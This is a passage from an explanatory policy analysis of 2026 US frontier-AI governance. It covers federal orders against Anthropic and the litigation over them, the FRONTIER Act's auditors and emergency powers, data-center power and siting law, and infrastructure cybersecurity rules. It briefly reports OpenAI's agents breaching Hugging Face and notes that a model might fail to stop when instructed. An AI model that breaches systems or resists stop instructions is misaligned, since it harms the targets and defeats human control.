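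The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that some individual answers might be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build a restricted device. But Commerce's letter required a license for the models as a whole, not just for such answers.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, arguing among other things that the models and their output were protected "informational materials". Commerce withdrew the order a week later, probably before any court could settle that question. A later challenge would also be difficult because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge agency decisions as unreasonable. The challenger would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act or violated the Constitution.

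Bullock calls the legal authority for the order potentially questionable and objects that Anthropic received no due process. He does not say whether the order was justified, because people disagree about how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He says the government was apparently caught by surprise and had to improvise, so he wants Congress to provide a proper procedure before the next emergency.

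### The supply-chain designation

Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its purchasing powers against Anthropic in a dispute over Claude Gov, a version of Claude for government customers. Anthropic's terms barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department insisted on permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that the model was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself.

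At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage or spy on government systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model without restrictions. Amodei then publicly confirmed his refusal.

The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced a cloud provider with a defense contract to drop Anthropic as a customer.

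Anthropic sued in both California and Washington. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism and not a response to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The court ruled against the government on three grounds, which Mondaq explains:

- Free speech: Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government failed to show that it would have acted the same way without them.
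- Due process: officials had damaged the company's reputation and cut it off from government contracts without meaningful notice or a chance to respond.
- Administrative law: the government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors, and the court held that Anthropic was not a "potential adversary", as the designation required.

The government argued that it was only managing its contracts. The judge replied that a buyer can end a contract without telling other companies to shun the seller. The court set aside all three actions: Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation.

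The separate case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was still pending in September. That court had already refused Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation, citing deference to military decisions during an active conflict with Iran. The refusal did not settle whether the designation is lawful, but it suggests the appeals court may give the government more leeway than the California judge did. The government could also appeal the August ruling.

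### Tiers and auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would place companies in three tiers. Companies in each tier would also have the duties of any lower tier. The table follows the text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
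| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that the incident rule would close the gap in the state laws on stolen weights, because three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

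A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules after publishing drafts for comment. Within 180 days, the rules would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state law does. A federal regulator could therefore reject a framework that covered every topic but contained only weak commitments.

The bill gives less detail on how this official would do the job. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office, and the bill's text supports that criticism. The post appears in a single definition, the commerce secretary fills it without a Senate vote, and the bill authorizes no staff or budget. Companies would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registration.

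The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple calculation, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The bill sets no maximum risk and does not require that the people exposed to the danger share in the benefits.

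To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and has adequate methods. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate. An IVO that missed a serious weakness could lose its license.

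The developer would still choose and pay the IVO. The bill would also protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if it was negligent, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky market, but it would leave the Under Secretary as almost the only source of pressure on IVOs to do the work well.

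It is also unclear whether a developer would have to fix the problems an IVO finds. The listed violations include failing to hire an IVO, denying it access and not submitting a response. Ignoring a recommendation is not among them, although the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Bullock had criticized GAAIA for a similar weakness.

The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could sue over violations. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. But a state could not sue over a violation that the federal attorney general was already pursuing, and if the state sued first, a later federal suit would put its case on hold. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore hold off the states by filing a case and moving slowly.

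### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training, the developer's internal use and public access, and it would normally extend to modified copies. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing that there was no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, so the decision should come by day 40 at the latest. The secretary chooses the hearing officer, but must disclose the information behind the order at the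 hearing and show that adequate evidence supports it.

A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

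The federal district court in Washington could review a final order, and its ruling could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Until a final order was issued, a provisional order could be challenged only on constitutional grounds. A developer could lose access to its own model for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence was sound, though the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan stresses the hearing and the secretary's burden of proof.

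The power may also be wider than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the catastrophe itself need not be imminent. A model with a small but material chance of causing a disaster within the next five years might qualify today. A court could read "imminent" more strictly, but the government would have a good argument from the definition against that reading.

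### Speed, secrecy and mistakes

| | June 2 order on testing | Fable 5 letter | Supply-chain designation | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The developer's consent | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Federal procurement law; no statute for the order to contractors | Section 8 of the bill |
| Notice | Developer decides whether to take part | None | A threat at a meeting; no formal process | Yes, unless there is no time |
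| Hearing | None | None; the company could apply for a license | None | On request, with a decision within 30 days |
| Publicity | Classified tests | Confidential letter, later leaked | Social media posts | Final orders, with redactions; Congress gets all orders |
| Court review | Little to review | Narrow | One ruling against the government; another case pending in September | After a final order; constitutional claims at any time |

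The government has good reasons to act quickly against some models. If a model can help intruders break into hospital computers, anyone with an account could use it to do so throughout a month of hearings. Secrecy can also help, because a public explanation of how to make a model attack a network might serve as instructions, and disclosure may expose the informant or intercepted message that alerted officials to the threat. Once Anthropic had switched off its models, though, the public knew that something was wrong, and confidentiality could protect only the details.

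In the supply-chain case, officials acted without hearing from Anthropic. They justified their haste partly by assuming that the company could alter Claude Gov after the military had installed it, which the court found was untrue. Anthropic's engineers could have explained the mistake in a short meeting, and a requirement to give even two days' notice might have prevented it.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety measure from a punishment. Commerce issued the Fable order in June, while Anthropic was suing the government over the designation. No evidence has emerged that the order was retaliation, and the concern about cyberattacks was plausible. But Commerce published no reasons, so customers and competitors had to guess, and Bullock describes much of the online commentary as speculation about motives.

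The FRONTIER Act would fix only part of this. If Commerce had issued the Fable order under section 8, it would have had to identify the danger, justify any lack of notice and send the order to four congressional committees within three days. Anthropic could have demanded the evidence. But because the order ended after 18 days, it would probably have stayed provisional. Commerce would then not have had to publish it, and no court could have reviewed the evidence behind it.

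The bill would make section 8 the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block an order that bypassed it. But the rule would cover only orders issued because of such a risk. Commerce could still invoke export law by arguing that it wanted to stop foreign companies from copying a model, and the Defense Department could still call a supplier untrustworthy. To rely on section 8 in either case, the developer would have to prove that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

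## Electricity and land for data centers

No American law in force in early December 2026 required a developer to get government approval before training a frontier model. But the data center used for training needs a site, building permits and a connection to the grid. Governments that control these can delay a project, make it more expensive or drive it to another state without writing any rule about AI.

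A data center's electricity supply limits how fast it can train a model. If each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts and performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a 400-megawatt (MW) data center could run about 267,000 chips. It would take roughly 11 days to reach 10^26 operations, the legal threshold for a frontier model. A 50 MW data center would take roughly 87 days. A state that blocks the larger site can therefore slow a developer's biggest training runs, but it cannot keep the developer below the threshold.

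This influence has other limits. Existing data centers keep running during a pause on new ones, and a building permit does not control which models a company trains there. A state that refuses a data center may avoid the noise and the strain on its grid, but its residents may still use a model trained elsewhere.

### How federal law divides electricity

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission of electricity and wholesale sales, in which the buyer, usually a utility, resells the power. States regulate power plants, local distribution lines and retail sales to final customers, and they decide where most power plants and transmission lines go. A data center normally buys electricity for its own use, so it is a retail customer regardless of its size.

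Most of Texas has its own grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. Wholesale sales within that grid do not count as interstate commerce under the Federal Power Act. The state's Public Utility Commission therefore regulates wholesale power and transmission as well as retail service, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has little authority there beyond reliability and security standards.

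Rules for wholesale power often affect the retail market, and vice versa. Two Supreme Court decisions from 2016 show how courts deal with this overlap. *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* concerned a federal rule that required wholesale market operators to pay some customers for using less electricity at busy times, at the same price power plants received for producing it. Power companies objected that a customer's decision not to buy retail power was a matter for the states.

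The Court upheld the rule by six votes to two. It reasoned that the payments directly affected wholesale prices, because lower demand let operators avoid using the most expensive plants. It also reasoned that FERC was regulating only wholesale transactions, even though these changed how much retail customers bought. The rule let state regulators keep their customers out of the scheme.

In *Hughes v. Talen*, Maryland wanted a company to build a gas-fired power plant. The company would sell the plant's capacity, a promise to have power available in a future year, in a regional auction under rules that FERC had approved. Maryland ordered its utilities to guarantee the company a different price for 20 years. If the auction paid $100 per unit and the guaranteed price was $140, the utilities would pay the company the $40 difference. If the auction paid $160, the company would pay them the extra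 $20.

The Court unanimously struck down the scheme because Maryland had in effect replaced a federal wholesale price with its own. It did not question other ways of supporting power plants, such as tax relief or grants of land. Under both decisions, a state may charge data centers a high retail rate, even if this reduces wholesale demand, but it may not change the wholesale price that a data center's supplier pays in a federal market.

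### The dispute over connecting large loads

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) standardize how large loads, meaning customers with high demand for electricity, connect to interstate transmission lines. He used a 1977 law that lets the secretary propose rules to the commission but leaves the decision to its members. According to FERC, the proposal covered loads above 20 MW. Wright raised the idea of a 60-day study for customers willing to cut their use when the grid is short of power. He also asked whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

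State regulators objected that connecting a final customer is part of retail service, which Congress left to them. Past practice supported them, because FERC had set terms for connecting power plants and wholesale buyers but had not claimed general authority over connecting retail customers. The Energy Department answered that a data center connected directly to an interstate transmission line uses a facility that FERC regulates, and that the terms of the connection affect the cost of transmission for everyone.

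On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each regional grid operator it regulates to justify or change its rules for large loads (National Law Review, *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). It did not write a single national rule, and Sorg and Paullin describe this outcome as less than the Trump administration wanted (*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). The law firm Willkie likens the orders to earlier proceedings that produced workable terms for each company while limiting the risk of lawsuits (*FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads*, 2026).

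One of the orders went to PJM, the company that operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centers to account for 30 of them. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over how PJM and its transmission companies study the effect of serving a large load, including which new lines or equipment the load requires. FERC suggested defining a large load as one of at least 50 megawatts that connects at more than 69 kilovolts.

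FERC left the states to decide the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of data centers. It added that it did not need to "comprehensively address" its authority over other aspects of connecting large loads. States therefore kept most of the authority they had defended, but FERC did not rule that the rest of the connection process belongs to them.

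Much of the dispute is about who pays for grid upgrades and new power plants. Suppose a transmission company spends $300 million on upgrades for a data center that then opens at half its planned size. Unless the developer has agreed to pay anyway, other customers may have to cover part of the cost through their transmission rates. FERC asked PJM to consider a standard agreement that would prevent this. In January, the governors of all 13 states had met with White House officials and called on PJM to charge the cost of new power plants to the suppliers of data centers that had neither secured their own new supply nor agreed to reduce their use in a shortage. Federal and state officials shared this goal, but neither could fully achieve it alone.

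FERC also protected state authority when it rejected most of grid operator PJM's plan for large loads on October 9 (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM had wanted to curtail, or temporarily cut, power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers.

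PJM and other major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC usually has 60 days to act when an operator proposes its own changes, so a decision on PJM's filing could come in January 2027. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not fix the problems it had identified (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

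### Texas pauses grid approvals

Texas had already passed its own law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. It mainly covers customers of 75 MW or more, who must pay for studies and disclose whether they are seeking similar connections elsewhere in the state. The disclosure helps planners avoid counting one project several times. Customers connecting after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency before cutting off homes.

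By August 2026, ERCOT's queue had reportedly grown to more than 1,800 projects with a total demand of 474 GW, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the projects were data centers. Many will probably never be built, as the chair of the Public Utility Commission said in June.

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit data centers before letting any more move forward. Projects that did not comply would be "denied connection to the Texas grid", according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Abbott complained that some data centers had failed to answer a state survey on their water and power use. The same day, ERCOT halted its first joint study of large customers and its approvals to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more.

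*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the audit covers about 250 to 300 projects with a combined future demand of 200 GW. Many other projects fall outside the pause, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). On September 21, Abbott ordered a second pause by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers.

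The environmental agency had resumed issuing permits by November 16, ending the second pause, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public notice as of November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. A developer could therefore get permission to build a data center but be unable to switch it on yet. ERCOT must report to the commission by December 10, and the commissioners plan to discuss its findings on December 17.

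Abbott could stop so much at once partly because Texas regulates both retail service and transmission on its own grid. A governor in PJM's territory might persuade state regulators to delay retail service, but could not order PJM to stop a transmission study that federal rules require.

### New York's moratorium and local bans

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers on July 14, 2026. Governor Hochul's order stops the state's environmental department from granting certain discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. In May, about 12 GW of large loads were waiting to connect to the state's grid. That is roughly the demand of 9 million homes, based on the conversion rate in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026).

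The moratorium does not apply to applications that the department had already found complete or to permits from local governments, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). It also exempts data centers used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. Under the earlier assumptions about chips, a data center just below 50 MW could still train a frontier model in about three months.

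The pause lasts until the state completes a review of data centers' effects on energy, water, air and noise. Hochul's office expected this to take up to a year, but the order sets no end date, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The pause was therefore probably still in force in early December. New York's legislature passed a separate bill in June that would cover much smaller data centers and add renewable energy and labor requirements, but Hochul had not received it when she issued her order.

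Maine's legislature passed a moratorium too, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. By July, at least 14 states had introduced or considered statewide restrictions, and more than 100 local governments had adopted or considered moratoriums. Local governments matter much more here than in the rest of the dispute over frontier AI because they usually decide where data centers can be built. Pressure for restrictions may grow after the November elections. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidates.

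President Trump criticized New York's order as harmful to the economy, but he cannot cancel it, just as he cannot cancel a state AI law. A developer could challenge a moratorium under the dormant Commerce Clause, but the case would be hard to win if the moratorium treats local and out-of-state companies alike.

### Approvals for one data center

The table lists the main approvals a developer would need to build a 400 MW data center outside Columbus, Ohio, in PJM's territory. The data center would use about as much electricity as 300,000 homes. In this example, the developer plans to buy power from the grid and install diesel generators for emergencies. The details vary by state.

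| What the developer needs | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Zoning approval for the land | City, township or county |
| Building permits | City or county building department, or the state |
| Water and sewer connections | Local utility |
| Study of the effect on the transmission grid, and any upgrades | PJM and the local transmission company, under rules that FERC approves |
| Retail electricity service | The local utility, on terms that the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approves |
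| New high-voltage lines to the site | Ohio Power Siting Board |
| Air permit for the diesel generators | Ohio Environmental Protection Agency, under state and federal law |
| Permit for stormwater during construction | Ohio Environmental Protection Agency |
| Permission to fill federally protected wetlands, if the site has any | U.S. Army Corps of Engineers |

FERC approves the rules for the transmission study but does not approve the data center. If the site has no protected wetlands, the developer may not need a permit from any federal agency. A township's refusal to rezone the land could end the project at that site, even if federal officials supported it.

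State regulators also decide much of what the project costs. In 2025, Ohio's commission required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data center that reserved 400 MW would have to pay for 340 MW even if it used only 200 MW.

The developer could depend less on the grid by building its own power plant. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers that share a site with a generator. *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (Morton, 2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW load that gets 900 MW from the plant beside it and buys only 100 MW of firm service from the grid. In the same proportions, the Ohio developer could buy 40 MW from the grid and generate 360 MW on site. It would still need state approval for the power plant,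 including a siting certificate and a further air permit.

### Power in exchange for safer models

A state could try to use these approvals to influence AI models, for example by refusing new retail service to a data center unless the AI developer using it had passed an outside safety audit. The Texas audit covers matters beyond the grid, such as noise, tax subsidies and a project's ownership, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*, but none of the questions listed in the article is about the safety of AI models.

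A state legislature has a good argument that it could lawfully impose such a condition on new data centers. The Federal Power Act leaves the terms of retail service to the states, and no federal statute on frontier models yet displaces a state audit rule. The condition would apply to a retail sale, so under the reasoning in *Electric Power Supply Association* its effect on wholesale demand should not invalidate it. The state could also defend the condition under its general power to protect health and safety.

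The case against the condition is stronger if a utility commission or governor imposes it alone. Commissions have only the powers their legislatures give them, and state utility laws generally require utilities to serve customers on reasonable terms without unfair discrimination. A developer could argue that the safety of its models is unrelated to the price or reliability of electricity. Local officials would face a similar objection, because zoning powers generally concern the effects of land use.

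Even a state legislature would have to word the condition carefully. Telling PJM to reject a data center's transmission study would interfere with a process over which FERC claims jurisdiction. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, section 9(b) could bar the audit requirement even though the state had made it a condition of electricity service.

The state might then try to justify its refusal on other grounds. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law prevented California from regulating radiation safety, but the state had justified the ban on economic grounds, because plants might become too costly if they had nowhere to put the waste. A state could likewise refuse a data center because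 of its cost to other electricity customers, but that reason would not support a demand to see the developer's safety tests.

A legislature could probably impose the condition today on new retail connections, but a commission probably could not without new legislation. The condition would have little effect if the developer could train the same model in a neighboring state. A large state with plenty of available power would have more influence, especially if developers could not find enough electricity elsewhere.

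FERC would have even less room to attach such a condition to transmission service. Its authority covers rates and the practices that directly affect them, and a model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not affect the price of moving electricity. The federal government has more freedom to set conditions as a landowner. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers, on terms that included cooperation with evaluations of national security risks from models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July.

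## Protecting grids, water and hospitals

Someone could use an AI model to target the grid that powers the data center where it was trained. Federal law treats a system as critical infrastructure if losing it would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidential directives sort these systems into 16 sectors. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists them, including energy, water and wastewater, health care, communications, financial services, transportation, dams, nuclear sites, and food and agriculture.

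The list gives each sector a federal agency to work with, such as the Energy Department for power, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, and the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals, but it imposes no duties on operators. Binding rules come from separate laws, which differ greatly between sectors. AI has no sector of its own, although developers and data centers would probably count as information technology.

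### Attacking a system and running one

AI could endanger a water plant if an intruder used a model to break into the plant's computers, or if the utility put a model in charge of the pumps and the model made a mistake.

Hacking a water system is already illegal, so another rule against it would add little. AI developers are easier to regulate than intruders. They can test a model before release, train it to refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts, and these measures protect every water system in the country. The measures work badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. Infrastructure operators therefore also need their own defenses.

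Thirty-five business associations, including groups for energy, health care and water utilities, wrote to congressional leaders on November 1, 2026. They warned that advanced AI systems can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, and that AI tools make sophisticated attacks faster and cheaper, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July, but neither that breach nor the letter shows how well a model could attack the equipment in a real water plant.

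When a utility uses a model to control equipment, the utility makes most of the decisions that matter for safety, such as which valves the model can open, what limits apply and whether staff can take over by hand. A developer cannot test its model in every plant, and a model that drafts letters well may be unfit to set a chlorine dose. Rules on operators therefore suit this case better than rules on developers, although some faults, such as a model failing to stop when instructed, may come from how the developer trained it.

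The three state frontier laws would rarely help with such a mistake. If a model set the wrong dose and made 20 people ill, the accident would fall far below the laws' threshold for catastrophic risk, and responsibility would rest with whoever regulates the utility.

### Power

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later, Congress made reliability standards for the grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject but cannot write one itself.

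NERC's security standards require companies to identify their important computer systems, control who can use them, check suppliers and plan for recovery after an attack. Control centers and large power plants have more duties than small facilities. The standards apply to private companies, city-owned utilities and cooperatives, including those in Texas. A violation can lead to a fine of more than $1 million per day.

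Because industry members vote on drafts, the standards benefit from the knowledge of people who run the grid, but the standards change slowly. In January 2023, FERC ordered a standard on detecting intruders inside company networks, and it approved one in June 2025. Companies then had at least three years to comply. AI developers released several generations of models while NERC and FERC were working on the text.

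The security standards apply to the computers that control the grid, whatever software they run. A company that let an AI model operate circuit breakers would have to protect that system from intruders, but the standards would not cover whether the model's decisions were sound. A separate NERC standard requires certified human operators in the main control rooms. This keeps a person responsible, but that person may not notice a model's mistake in time.

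Federal standards cover the high-voltage system and leave local distribution to the states. Congress also let states protect the reliability of their own electric service as long as their actions don't conflict with a federal standard. A state could probably require a person to approve an AI system's decisions about local lines. It would find it harder to impose the same rule on a regional control center, where waiting for approval might prevent the operator from meeting a federal standard.

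### Water

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 3,300 people. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the EPA sets national standards and nearly every state enforces them. State inspectors usually visit each community system every three years to check its equipment and operation.

On March 3, 2023, the EPA sent the states a memorandum saying that these inspections must also cover cybersecurity. The agency reasoned that existing regulations already required inspectors to examine a plant's equipment, which now included computers that controlled pumps and treatment. A state that found a serious weakness would have to make the utility correct it.

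Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public notice and comment that a new rule requires. They also pointed to a 2018 law in which Congress addressed water cybersecurity only for systems serving more than 3,300 people. They said the EPA was extending similar duties to small utilities that Congress had left out.

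The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it that October. The judges never decided whether the agency had exceeded its authority. The EPA could try again through a formal rule, but the states could renew their argument about the 2018 law, so new legislation would be safer.

For now, the 2018 law is the main federal requirement. Every five years, larger water systems must assess their risks, including cyber risks, and update their emergency plans. They certify to the EPA that they have done this but do not send it the assessments. In May 2024 the agency reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September had violated the law's basic requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment.

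States can require more, as New Jersey does by making most water systems with more than 500 connections maintain a cybersecurity program. Water industry groups have supported a bill to create a body like NERC that would write national standards under EPA supervision. Such a body would bring in more expertise than a state inspector is likely to have, but small utilities would still need money to meet the standards.

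Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that an industry group called for better information sharing in late July 2026, after attacks on water and wastewater systems in several states.

### Hospitals

Hospitals answer to several regulators. The federal health department enforces security rules for patient data under HIPAA, the health privacy law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and since 2023 the makers of new internet-connected devices have had to show how they will find and fix security flaws. Hospitals that take payment from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, must also have emergency plans. State inspectors usually check those plans on the federal government's behalf, and states also license hospitals.

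The HIPAA rules require backups and a plan for computer failures, but they do not set a minimum time that a hospital must be able to treat patients without its computers. During an outage, a hospital could have to turn ambulances away even if all its medical records were protected.

New York has added its own requirements. Since October 2024, its general hospitals have had to report serious cyber incidents to the state health department within 72 hours. A year later, the state began requiring them to have a full cybersecurity program with a named person in charge.

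Oversight of an AI system in a hospital depends on what the system does. If it detects tumors in scans, the FDA will probably regulate it as a medical device. If it assigns beds or schedules nurses, the FDA probably will not, although a bad decision could harm patients. The hospital would then be responsible for evaluating the system, under whatever general duties its state license imposes.

### Montana's law on AI in control

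Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on April 16, 2025, applies across sectors and mainly limits regulation. A state or local government may restrict the lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test that few restrictions survive. The act also creates a duty for critical infrastructure. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counts 22 categories of covered facilities, including power plants and water systems.

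Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the operator of such a facility to write a reasonable risk management policy if a "critical" AI system controls the facility even in part. The operator must consider a recognized framework, such as NIST's, but can wait until after deploying the system to write the policy, and the section sets no deadline. It also does not require the operator to test the system or send the policy to anyone. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance, so a power company may have nothing new to do.

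The definitions narrow the duty further. A system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. In other AI laws, the term often refers to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. Setting the pressure in a water main would not fit that meaning. But a court would probably read the term more broadly here, because otherwise the duty would cover almost nothing.

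The exclusions in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) could matter more for frontier models. They cover technology that communicates in natural language to answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content, if its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A chatbot that advised a plant operator could therefore fall outside the duty even if the operator always followed its advice. The exclusion would apply less clearly to a model that moved the valves itself.

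The original bill required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control and restore human control within a reasonable time. The legislature removed that requirement, which would have helped staff more in an emergency than a written policy.

Other states have considered similar duties. The version of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* that a House committee approved would require a policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The policy would have to conform to a recognized framework, whereas Montana requires operators only to consider one. Barkley and Chinault's *right to compute explained* supports such laws and describes another bill in South Carolina, but lists only Montana's as enacted. New Hampshire's version did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

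California's SB 833 would have required human oversight when state agencies use AI to run critical infrastructure (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). It passed the Senate 37 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it on August 13, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 833*). Its author, Senator McNerney, also introduced SB 1011, which would have required human oversight of AI in electric and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). He moved that bill to the inactive file in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

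Neither of the main House proposals would clearly displace a law like Montana's, because both let states regulate the companies that use AI.

### Sharing information about attacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical details of attacks with the government and each other. A power company that spots a malicious program can send a description to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA, which has the same initials as the law, can then alert other companies before the attacker reaches them. In 2020 the department shared 12 million such details with private companies, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025).

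Sharing is voluntary, so the act tries to remove the legal risks by protecting companies from lawsuits over properly shared information and exempting the sharing from antitrust law. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls the act's preemption of state law critical to companies' willingness to take part. The preemption covers only state laws that restrict or regulate the activities the act authorizes. A state privacy law could not stop a utility from sharing an attacker's malware, but the state could still set security requirements for the utility.

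Congress has repeatedly renewed the act for short periods. It expired on September 30, 2025, and a temporary measure revived it through January 30, 2026 (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*, 2026). After another brief lapse, Congress renewed it through September and then through December 11. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has blocked a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech.

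The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, a July vote to begin debate on its own defense bill failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. MeriTalk reported that the 35 business associations urged Congress in their November letter to keep the extension in the final bill. The GAAIA draft would also extend the act through fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. If the act lapses, companies could still share much of the same information, but their lawyers would have more reason to hold it back.

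### The unfinished reporting rule

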